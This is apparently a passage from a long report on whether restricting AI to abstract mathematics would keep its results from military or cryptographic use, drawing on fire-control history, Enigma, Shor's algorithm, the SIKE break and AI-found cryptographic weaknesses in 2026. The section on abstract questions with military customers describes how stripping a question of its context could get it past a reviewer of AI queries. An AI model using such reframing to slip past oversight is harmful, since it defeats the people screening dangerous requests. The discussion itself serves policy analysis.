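The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had no contract to improve anti-aircraft guns, had already worked out a theory essentially similar to Wiener's. Wiener clearly rediscovered it independently, since he says he learned of Kolmogorov's work only when his own account was well under way.

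To test the idea, Bigelow built a device that moved a spot of light across a wall while a person tried to follow it with another. The controls were sluggish and designed to feel wrong, so the person strayed from the track somewhat as a pilot might. The predictor anticipated these movements well enough to impress visitors from the committee in July 1942. One of them, the Bell Labs mathematician George Stibitz, recalled feeling that his mind was being read. Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's work on aiming, wondered whether the predictor was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

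In their introduction, Najafi and Galison point out that the project's success depended partly on the kind of pilot Wiener imagined in the aircraft. His statistics could help only if enemy pilots in combat departed from a straight course in much the same ways as the pilots he had studied.

### The test against Bode's method

Wiener and Bigelow tested the predictor on records of two real flights, numbered 303 and 304, from an Army station in North Carolina. They compared it with the much simpler memory-point method, which Bode had proposed at Bell Labs. This method extends a straight line from a remembered position through the present one. With a memory of 10 seconds and a prediction 20 seconds ahead, the predicted position is three times the present position minus twice the old one. An aircraft that was at 1,000 yards 10 seconds ago and is now at 2,000 should therefore reach 4,000 in another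 20 seconds.

Wiener reported these numbers of hits, counting any prediction within 40 yards:

| Flight | Wiener's method | Memory-point method |
|---|---|---|
| 303 | 43 | 41 |
| 304 | 48 | 53 |
| Both | 91 | 94 |

Wiener designed his method to minimize mean square error, and it had the smaller error on both flights. It still scored slightly fewer hits, partly because a few very bad predictions early in flight 303 had dominated the calculation of the weights.

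A second comparison in January 1943 was no more encouraging. Bode's original version, which kept the starting point of the track as its fixed memory, scored 41 hits over the two flights. Adding a statistical correction raised the total to 72, but using the position ten seconds earlier as the memory point gave 77 hits without any statistics.

Wiener concluded that the design of long-range predictors had reached diminishing returns. He thought the main obstacle was that an aircraft could change course while the shell was in the air, which no calculation could prevent. He advised the committee to concentrate on equipment that was quick to make and simple to use. A fair trial of the statistical method would need records of perhaps hundreds of flights. He recommended that work for the long term because he did not expect it to help in the current war.

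The committee ended the project that month. Mindell finds this a little odd, because Wiener's two contracts had cost only about $30,000 and Weaver later counted the theory of smoothing among the group's outstanding contributions. Mindell suggests that Wiener may not have fitted into the committee's close-knit culture. That is possible, but Wiener's machine was more complicated than its rival and no better at hitting aircraft, so a wartime committee had an obvious reason to drop it.

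According to a note in Wiener's report, Duncan Stewart, an engineer who later joined the committee, had also developed Bode's rival method, considerably earlier and without Bode's knowledge.

### The defense against the V-1

The US Army instead used the M-9 director, which originated with Donald Parkinson, a Bell Labs physicist. In the spring of 1940 he was working on an instrument in which a small electrical component controlled the motion of a pen. He dreamed that the same component was controlling an anti-aircraft gun that never missed, and realized when he woke that it could control a real gun.

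The M-9 made almost the same calculation as the mechanical directors before it, using voltages instead of gears. Mindell says it introduced no innovations in computation. The Army wanted more directors so urgently that it ordered 200 in November 1941, without waiting for tests of the prototype. In those tests, the prototype performed about as well as the older directors or slightly worse. Bell Labs soon built the T-15, which used the memory-point method. It was about twice as accurate and reached an answer two to three times faster, but the M-9 was already in production, and the Army never adopted the T-15.

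Two other inventions made the M-9 much more useful. The SCR-584 radar could follow an aircraft automatically, using a feedback loop that kept its beam centered on the target. The proximity fuze, a miniature radar inside the shell, detonated it near the target, so the shell only had to pass close enough, whereas a shell with an ordinary time fuze also had to burst at the right moment.

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a bomb. It flew straight at a constant height, the kind of flight that directors were designed for. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defenses, wrote in a despatch printed by The London Gazette (1948) that gunners for the first time had "targets that could not dodge".

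At first the gunners still missed most of the V-1s. The V-1 flew too high and fast for light guns, but so low that it crossed the heavy guns' view before their crews could aim by hand. In late June the new radars and directors began to arrive. In mid-July Hill moved the guns from the hills south of London to the coast, together with 23,000 men and women. The radars worked better there, and gunners could use proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous to fire over towns and farms.

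A table in the British official history, *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, shows the effect. The percentages are shares of the bombs that the defenders observed:

| Period in 1944 | Bombs observed | Destroyed by guns | Destroyed by fighters | Destroyed by all defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to July 15 | 2,934 | 261 (9%) | 925 (32%) | 1,241 (42%) |
| July 16 to September 5 | 3,791 | 1,199 (32%) | 847 (22%) | 2,222 (59%) |

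Mindell gives somewhat higher totals for the guns, 343 and 1,286, over slightly different dates. In both sets of figures, the guns' success rate more than tripled. The British government's weekly figures at the time rose even more steeply. The guns shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their zone in the first week after the move, and 74% in the last week. These rates are higher than those in the table partly because they leave out bombs that never came within the guns' reach.

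### How much of the success was theory?

None of it came from Wiener's theory, since engineers had designed both the M-9 and the SCR-584 before he finished his work. The rapid improvement during the summer is also hard to credit to any theory, because the mathematics of prediction stayed the same from June to September while the equipment, the position of the guns and the skill of the crews all changed. Members of the radar's design team went from battery to battery along the coast, adjusting the sets and training their operators.

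Feedback theory contributed more, because it helped engineers build motors and radars that followed a target without overshooting. Bell Labs analyzed the whole electrical director as a kind of amplifier, using methods it had developed for telephone lines. But the radar could also send its measurements to the Army's mechanical directors, so the Army might have managed without the electrical one, though probably not as well.

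Historians disagree about how much credit Wiener deserves for joining the study of communication to the study of control. He claimed much of it in his memoirs. Mindell thinks earlier historians, including Galison, paid too much attention to Wiener and too little to the engineers around him. In May 1941, for example, MIT engineer Harold Hazen proposed studying the human gunner as one component in a feedback system, an idea often associated with Wiener's later work. If Mindell is right, the field would have developed in much the same direction without Wiener.

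### The Kalman filter

Wiener's theory became useful after the war, when engineers built on it in their work on estimation, which means working out the true state of something from imperfect measurements. His restricted 1942 report had circulated among wartime researchers, and it appeared as a book in 1949, although Wiener had by then refused to give it to a missile researcher.

The theory assumed a very long record of the past, but a gunner might see a target for only a few seconds. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, an engineer in Baltimore whose research the US Air Force partly funded, published a different solution to the same problem. A Kalman filter stores only its latest estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The computer uses each new measurement to update both and can then discard the measurement.

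A ferry leaving a pier shows how this works. The navigator estimates that the ferry is 100 meters out. The variance of this estimate, which is its expected squared error, is 16, so a typical error is the square root of 16, or 4 meters. A radar measurement then gives 110 meters, with a variance of 4 and a typical error of 2 meters. The filter combines them in three steps:

1. Calculate the gain, which is the weight to give the measurement: 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8.
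2. Move the estimate by that fraction of the difference: 100 + 0.8 × (110 − 100) = 108 meters.
3. Reduce the variance: (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2.

The new estimate is closer to the radar's figure because the radar is more reliable. If the two sources' errors are independent, the new estimate's typical error is about 1.8 meters, which is smaller than that of either source alone.

The gain of 0.8 is best by Wiener's least-squares criterion. If the measurement gets weight w, the expected squared error is 16(1 − w)² + 4w². This is lowest at w = 0.8, where it equals 3.2, compared with 5 at w = 0.5 and 3.4 at w = 0.9.

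The filter then predicts where the ferry will be at the next radar measurement. At 5 meters per second, the ferry will be 158 meters out after ten seconds. Wind and current make this less certain, so the filter increases the variance, perhaps from 3.2 to 5.2. In most real uses, the filter estimates both position and velocity in three dimensions, but the cycle of prediction and correction is the same.

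University of Illinois' *Feedback Control after 1940* notes that the Apollo Moon program was an early user of the method. The spacecraft's computer had very little memory, so not having to store old measurements was a great advantage. An astronaut could measure the angle between a star and a landmark on the Earth or the Moon, and the computer would revise its estimate of the spacecraft's position and velocity. Prediction was also much easier than for an anti-aircraft gunner, because a coasting spacecraft follows the laws of gravity and does not take evasive action.

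Ships, aircraft and missiles now use Kalman filters for navigation, and radar systems use them to track moving objects. But Kalman's paper was probably not strategically decisive by itself. Peter Swerling at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US Air Force, had published a similar method for tracking satellites a year earlier. The filter also needed accurate sensors and digital computers, which governments were already funding.

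### Pontryagin's maximum principle

Demand for theory was just as strong in the Soviet Union. Bissell writes in *History of Automatic Control* that the need to control missiles during the Cold War drove the rapid growth of modern control theory in both East and West.

Lev Pontryagin, a mathematician in Moscow, had made his name in topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when they are stretched or bent. In 1955 Soviet air force officers asked him and his colleagues how an aircraft could complete a maneuver in the shortest time. The group generalized the problem to finding the sequence of control settings that gives the best result for any system that obeys known equations and has limits on its controls. Their answer, announced the following year, is called Pontryagin's maximum principle.

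Suppose, for example, that a train has to travel 400 meters between two stops and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 meter per second every second. It gets there fastest by accelerating as hard as possible for 20 seconds, which covers 200 meters, and then braking as hard as possible for another 20.

The principle proves that no gentler plan is faster. It attaches a changing weight to each quantity that describes the system, here p₁ for the train's position and p₂ for its speed. On the fastest journey, the acceleration a must maximize p₁v + p₂a at every moment, where v is the speed. The graph of p₂ over time is a straight line, so p₂ changes sign at most once. The fastest plan is therefore full acceleration while p₂ is positive and full braking once it is negative.

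The general theorem does not mention aircraft, and people have since applied it to subjects as different as drug doses and fishing quotas. Magnus Hestenes, an American mathematician, had come close to the same result in a 1950 RAND report on paths of least time, which also had a military sponsor.

### Abstract questions with military customers

In control theory, military demand often came before the theory. An observer who knew who was paying Wiener or visiting Pontryagin could have guessed that their results might affect weapons. This history supports the case for oversight better than the history of number theory does, because Fermat and Euler had no military customers whose interest could have alerted an overseer.

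But a restriction to abstract problems would not have used that information. Someone could put Wiener's question to an AI by giving it the autocorrelations of a sequence and the sequence's last eleven values, then asking for the weighted sum that best predicts the value 20 steps ahead. This is ordinary statistics, and an economist might ask the same thing about prices. Pontryagin's group removed the aircraft from the officers' question in order to solve it, which also put the question in the form least likely to alarm a reviewer.

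Checking who is asking would catch some of these cases and miss others. American engineers designed stealth aircraft with the help of a diffraction theory that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly. A reviewer who turned Wiener away because he was working on guns would have had no such reason to stop Kolmogorov, who reached essentially the same theory first.

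## Codebreaking: can a theorem act without a factory?

Wiener's statistics needed radars, motors and guns to hit an aircraft, and the physics of fission needed half a million workers to become a weapon. Codebreaking can need much less. A cipher protects messages only as long as nobody can do a certain calculation in a reasonable time without the key. Someone who finds a way to do it may only have to write a program, which could run on computers millions of people already own.

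Codebreaking poses a serious problem for confining AI to abstract problems, because how quickly anyone can do a calculation is a mathematical question. Some theoretical breaks took effect within weeks, but one has waited more than thirty years for suitable hardware, and others may never threaten a real message.

### Rejewski and the Enigma machine

The German army's Enigma machine replaced each letter of a message with another. When an operator pressed a key, a current ran through a plugboard, three wired wheels called rotors, and a reflector, then returned by another path and lit a lamp beside the replacement letter. At least one rotor turned with every keypress, so the replacements kept changing.

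Poland's Cipher Bureau put Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician, to work on Enigma in the autumn of 1932. He treated each position of the machine as a permutation, or rearrangement, of the alphabet. German operators chose a three-letter setting for every message and typed it twice at the start, so the first and fourth letters of the coded text always stood for the same letter. Rejewski used this repetition to write equations connecting the permutations.

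Every permutation breaks up into cycles. If A becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A, while B and E replace each other, there is one cycle of three letters and one of two. Swapping the names A and B throughout gives a permutation in which B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes B, while A and E replace each other. The cycles contain different letters, but their lengths are still three and two. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had proved that renaming never changes the lengths.

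Enigma's plugboard only renamed letters in this way. Its six cables could be connected in 100,391,791,500 ways, but none of them changed the lengths of the cycles Rejewski calculated from intercepted messages. Those lengths depended only on the order and positions of the rotors, which allowed 6 × 26³ = 105,456 possibilities. A theorem that mathematics students learned at university had reduced the search for each day's settings by a factor of a hundred billion.

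The Poles needed to know how the rotors were wired before they could search for settings, but Rejewski's equations had too many unknowns. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, had been selling documents to French intelligence, which passed them to Poland. The documents included instructions for the machine and the daily settings for September and October 1932, which gave Rejewski the plugboard connections for two months of messages. He first made a wrong assumption about how the keyboard was connected to the rotors, then guessed that the connections were in alphabetical order, and he had the rotor wiring around the end of December.

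Rejewski later called the stolen material decisive. He had thought of a way to manage without the lists, but it was tedious and relied on luck. John Lawrence, a mathematician who studied the equations in 2005, estimated that Rejewski would have needed about four years for a reasonable chance of success that way.

Reading messages regularly also took machines. A Warsaw firm built copies of Enigma, and the Poles designed a device called the cyclometer to find the cycle lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings. This took more than a year. The Germans then changed the reflector, and later the way operators sent their settings, so the Poles had to start again. They built a machine called the bomba to search through the rotor positions automatically. In December 1938 the Germans gave operators five rotors to choose from instead of three, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to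 60. Poland could not afford ten times as many machines, and in July 1939 its codebreakers showed their work to the British and French.

Even so, applying the theory took very few resources compared with nuclear physics. A handful of people in Poland were reading German army messages by January 1933, weeks after Rejewski found the wiring. This did not save the country from invasion in 1939. The larger effect came through Britain, which had about 200 codebreaking machines by the end of the war. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought that Allied codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years, although his estimate includes ciphers that Rejewski never worked on.

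### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Such a computer stores information in quantum states called qubits. For a few kinds of problem, including factoring, a programmer can arrange the calculation so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones remain. Nobody had built a useful quantum computer then, so the result was entirely theoretical.

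Shor discovered a fast way for a quantum computer to find the period of a repeating sequence, which is the number of steps before it repeats. For example, if we divide the powers of 2 by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. For a 600-digit number, the sequence could be too long for any ordinary computer to follow until it repeats. Miller's work in the 1970s had already connected these periods with factoring, so a fast way to find them was also a fast way to factor. Shor showed that a similar method solves the discrete logarithm problem, including the version used in elliptic-curve cryptography.

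With Shor's method, doubling the length of the number being factored multiplies the work by about eight. With the best methods for ordinary computers, going from 1,024 to 2,048 binary digits multiplies the work by roughly four billion. Longer keys therefore protect well against ordinary computers but poorly against a large quantum computer.

The attack still needs a quantum computer able to break current encryption, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that none is available yet. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million qubits of realistic quality and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. Theorists had cut the number of qubits needed by about 95% in six years without building anything.

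Defenders began responding to Shor's result long before attackers could use it. NIST opened an international competition to replace the vulnerable algorithms in 2017, according to Quanta Magazine's *'Post-Quantum' Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022). It released the first three main standards on August 13, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to move faster. Matishak and Martin report that the most important systems must adopt new methods of agreeing on keys by 2030 and new signatures by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest.

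Governments are hurrying to prepare for large quantum computers, which nobody has yet, because an enemy can record messages now and decrypt them later. US agencies warned of this in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). Suppose a diplomat sends a cable in 2026 that must stay secret for 20 years. If an enemy stores it and gets a large quantum computer in 2040, the cable is exposed six years too early, even if the embassy changed its encryption in 2030. Digital signatures are less urgent, since a computer built in 2040 cannot affect a signature check made in 2026.

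### SIKE and Kani's theorem

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, used elliptic curves in a new way that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. Two users each follow a secret route through an enormous network of curves. Each step is an isogeny, a map from one curve to another that preserves the addition of points. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying key exchange, SIDH, in 2011.

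For a decade the best general attacks were too slow to be practical. On an ordinary computer they took about ⁴√p steps, where p is a large, publicly known prime (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). The smallest version NIST was considering used a 434-bit prime, so an attack needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which would take about ten million billion years at a billion steps a second.

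On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the competition. Twenty-five days later, a post on NIST's public forum drew attention to a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium (Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). They had recovered a key for the smallest version in 62 minutes on a single processor core. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* gives their times for all four versions:

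| Version | Intended security level | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | about 1 hour 2 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | about 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | about 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | about 20 hours 37 minutes |

Making the keys longer, a common response to a better attack, would not have saved SIKE. By the old estimate, breaking the largest version should have taken about 2⁷⁹ times as much work as breaking the smallest, but with the new attack it took only about 20 times as long.

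The attack depended on a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997, as Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC* recounts. Mathematicians can glue two elliptic curves together to make a two-dimensional object, and Kani found a condition for when a map from such a pair leads to an object that splits into two curves again. He was counting a certain family of curves and had no cipher in mind, and SIDH did not exist for another fourteen years. The attack also uses extra information that the two users share during the exchange, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *SIKE Broken* (2022).

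Kani's theorem was harmless when he published it. It became dangerous because other people later designed a system with a weakness it could expose, and for eleven years after that, nobody publicly connected the theorem to the system. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a closely related attack and posted it in August 2022, so SIKE would probably have been broken soon even without Castryck and Decru.

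The break ended SIKE's chances of becoming a standard, and its designers advised people not to use it. As far as anyone knows, the break exposed no secret messages. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with ordinary elliptic-curve encryption, so an attacker would have had to break both. If NIST had chosen SIKE a few years earlier and companies had relied on it alone, anyone with a laptop, the published program and recordings of those companies' traffic could have begun reading it that weekend.

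This was NIST's second such surprise in 2022. In February, the cryptographer Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a proposed signature scheme, in 53 hours on a standard laptop. Both schemes failed during a public competition held partly to find weak candidates before anyone depended on them.

### The lattice papers

NIST's main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattice problems. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems, which unreleased Claude models had found. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier.

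Describing a general lattice in hundreds of dimensions takes a large table of numbers. To get shorter keys and faster calculations, the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA chose structured lattices, in which a small part of the table determines the rest. Cryptographers had long wondered whether this structure could also help an attacker. Anthropic's algorithm is evidence that it does, at least when the lattice is extremely large and the attacker has a quantum computer.

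In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), 21 cryptographers from universities and industry reviewed the work. For lattices with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the new algorithm takes about n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. This number eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the number of steps grows with n, and it may not be informative for the sizes used in practice.

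A made-up example shows how an asymptotic improvement can fail to matter. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n^(100 log₂ n), which equals 2^(100 (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the new attack is much slower, taking 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ steps against 2²⁵⁶. At n = 65,536, it is much faster, taking 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰ steps against 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, but nobody uses keys of that size or could ever run either attack.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. The review group estimated that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far out of reach. The new algorithm gains its advantage as components get larger, but the standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of size 256.

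The group nevertheless expected improvements soon and did not know whether these would make the actual standards easier to break. It recommended that organizations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. It advised against waiting because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

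Security engineers gave similar advice for a different reason. ML-KEM is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage, so a practical attack would affect a huge number of people. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace keys might expose more than the new algorithm could.

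Anthropic also found no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Three of its papers strengthened the case for cryptography built on unstructured lattices, even though it is slower. An AI working on abstract problems had therefore helped cryptographers judge which of two designs to trust for the long term, before anyone could exploit the weaker one.

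### The warning of December 2

Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing the discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. On October 1, the agency had still described the migration as protection against quantum computers (NSA, 2026). In December it presented the AI discoveries as a threat alongside quantum computing.

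On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies denied an "immediate and widespread threat" in the joint statement that Matishak and Martin quote. The two messages are compatible, because a weakness can be too expensive for most attackers to exploit today and still be a good reason to replace equipment that will remain in service for twenty years. An existing rule also requires new equipment for national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027.

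In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for these systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not describe any of them as broken. It suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where operators could not upgrade yet, and it left the lattice standards in place.

On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery behind the warning concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's lattice papers and was "not in the same ballpark" as that work. Many readers had assumed the warning was about those papers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the two. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether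 the threat involved quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. That could mean an attack would take resources only a state has, but he did not say what it would require.

NIST (2026) announced the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, based on the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST was apparently referring to the published lattice papers, and that it said nothing about the private discoveries.

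### The joint statement of December 5

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the systems have. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

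The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the work took place "in recent months" but did not give the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say whether both had found the same weakness, how much an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer.

The two sets of findings are easy to confuse, since Anthropic was involved in both and the announcements came within a week:

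| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses confirmed on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found with | Unreleased Claude models | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Cryptography affected | Mathematics behind newer standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some older cryptography in use on the internet, not named |
| Method | Published | Withheld |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not disclosed |
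| Cost of an attack | Far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations for the smallest versions | Not disclosed |

Outsiders have tried to supply the missing details. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, who suspects there is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. He based this partly on which methods the NSA wanted removed and partly on the lack of news about better quantum computers. Soghoian adds that Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one widely used curve was broken. Nobody with official knowledge has publicly confirmed these accounts.

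Cryptographers often call a system broken when somebody finds an attack that takes fewer steps than its designers promised, even if the attack is impractical. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would count, but at a trillion steps a second it would still take 40 billion years. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement two days later confirmed weaknesses but did not show that anyone could use them to read a message.

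The companies' plans suggest that they take the problem seriously. They had expected to replace their older encryption over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems ready sooner. The work is costly, and a company that expected no practical attack for decades would have little reason to rush it. They are also hurrying because, as they warned, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

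It is too early to say whether these findings are strategically decisive. They are if a government has used one to read previously unreadable traffic, but there is no public evidence of this. They have already changed how governments and companies protect themselves, as Shor's algorithm did, but within months instead of decades.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for more than twenty years to argue that many problems have no fast solution. The refutation was more fundamental than the lattice papers but caused no comparable alarm about encryption.

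The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. In one version, a host is deciding which of n dishes to serve. Each guest names three wishes, such as "serve fish" or "don't serve nuts", and the host must satisfy at least one of each guest's wishes. Trying every menu takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that every method takes at least cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number c greater than 1.

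OpenAI's model found a method that eventually beats cⁿ for every such c. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a proof checked in Lean and simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic announced its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16. Many theorems that assumed the hypothesis lost their support.

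No one has reported that the refutation broke any deployed cryptography. A method can refute the hypothesis and still be useless for problems of any size that people will ever encounter. For instance, a method that took 2^(1000n / log₂ n) steps would refute it, but would be faster than trying every menu only when log₂ n exceeded 1,000, which means more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dishes. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

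The systems that protect the internet also did not rely on the hypothesis. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, but mathematicians have known how to factor in less than exponential time since the 1980s, and engineers chose RSA key lengths with this in mind. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attacker could in principle rewrite the search for the key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle might have 10,000 unknowns. Even a method that solved a puzzle with n unknowns in only 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would then need about 2⁷⁵³ steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key.

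The refutation did have some consequences for cryptography in theory. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The group treats these attacks as separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm and did not list them as a threat to current standards, but they give cryptographers another reason to study structured lattices closely.

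In October, OpenAI's larger release of mathematics had already made leading cryptographers worry about what further progress might bring, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. The refutation shows why a theorem's importance is a poor measure of its danger. It changed a whole branch of computer science but is not known to have exposed any messages, while Kani's much less famous theorem helped two people break a candidate standard in about an hour.

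### When a break takes effect at once

A theorem can take effect immediately if people already use a system that depends on the assumption it removes, and if attackers have the resources to run the attack. Enigma met both conditions once Rejewski had the stolen lists. Shor's algorithm threatens systems that billions of people use, but nobody yet has the hardware the attack requires. Castryck and Decru's attack needed little computation, but no one relied on SIKE alone. The lattice algorithm applies to the mathematics of widely deployed standards, but it requires more computation than any conceivable machine could perform.

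Both conditions can change while the theorem stays the same. More people use ML-KEM every month, so a practical attack on it would do more harm next year than this year. The computing resources an attack needs usually fall, as they did in Gidney's estimates, because other researchers improve a method once they know it exists. An attack that becomes practical in ten years will also expose messages sent now, if someone has recorded them.

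A reviewer who saw only the wording of an abstract problem could not judge either condition. The resources an attack needs often become clear only after somebody has found it and worked out the details. To judge whether anyone depends on the assumption, the reviewer would have to know what cryptography phones, banks and armies use. In 2010 a fast way to find a hidden route between elliptic curves would have interested a small group of mathematicians. If NIST had standardized SIKE and browsers had adopted it, the same method could have exposed much of the world's web traffic.

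## How long theory took to reach use

Kani's theorem existed for 25 years before anyone used it against a cipher, while Rejewski's equations enabled Poland to read German messages within weeks. The argument that confining AI to abstract problems would delay the use of its results depends on which of these timescales is more typical, and on whether that will change.

### The cases side by side

| Result | Date | First strategic use | Lag | What filled the gap |
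|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming letters keeps the cycle lengths of a permutation | 19th century | Reading Enigma, January 1933 | At least 32 years | A machine cipher to attack, stolen key lists |
| Euler's theorem | 1763 | RSA, 1977 (published design) | 214 years | Computers, the idea of public keys, fast tests for primes |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976 | STU-III telephone, mid-1980s | About 10 years | Faster and cheaper chips |
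| Elliptic curves for encryption | 1985 | US signature standard, 2000 | 15 years | Years of scrutiny and persuasion |
| Nyquist's theory of stability | 1932 | Radar-directed guns, 1944 | 12 years | Radar, electronics and a war |
| Explanation of fission | Early 1939 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 6½ years | Measurements, factories, $2 billion |
| Frisch–Peierls calculation | March 1940 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 5 years 5 months | The same |
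| Kalman filter | 1960 | Crewed flights to the Moon, 1968 (civilian) | 8 years | Small digital computers |
| Shor's algorithm | 1994 | No attack yet; US standards to resist one, 2024 | 30 years to the defense | A large quantum computer is still missing |
| Kani's theorem | 1997 | Attack on SIKE, 2022 (no known victims) | 25 years | The design of SIDH, then somebody noticing the connection |
| Weaknesses that AI companies confirmed in December 2026 | 2026 | NSA order to hurry, December 2 | Months | Not disclosed |

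The median lag is 12 years, but it would change if the list included a few different cases.

Theoretical results reached use quickly when somebody was already waiting for them, even if applying them took a huge effort. The atomic bomb required half a million workers but was ready in six and a half years, because a frightened government was paying for it. When nobody was looking for a result, the lag was long even if the application took little work. The attack on SIKE ran in an hour on one processor core, but it came 25 years after the theorem it relied on.

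### Where the clock starts

RSA came 214 years after Euler's theorem but only about one year after Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public keys. At GCHQ, Cocks found almost the same mathematics nearly four years after Ellis's paper, and a few hours after a colleague described the problem to him.

The delay counted from Euler is long mostly because the world had no computers for most of that time. Once the question was clear, a mathematician could act quickly, as Cocks did from the afternoon he heard the problem. For a theorem that an AI proves today, the shorter delays are usually the better guide, because cheap computers and the internet already exist. The longer delays are relevant when an important ingredient is still missing, as the quantum computer is for Shor's algorithm.

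The lag also depends on the end point chosen. The table uses RSA's publication, but public-key cryptography did not spread widely until the 1990s. Using that later date would add some 15 years.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense studied what its research spending had produced. Chalmers Sherwin, a senior research official, and Raymond Isenson, an Army colonel, led the study, called Project Hindsight. It worked backward from 20 finished pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft.

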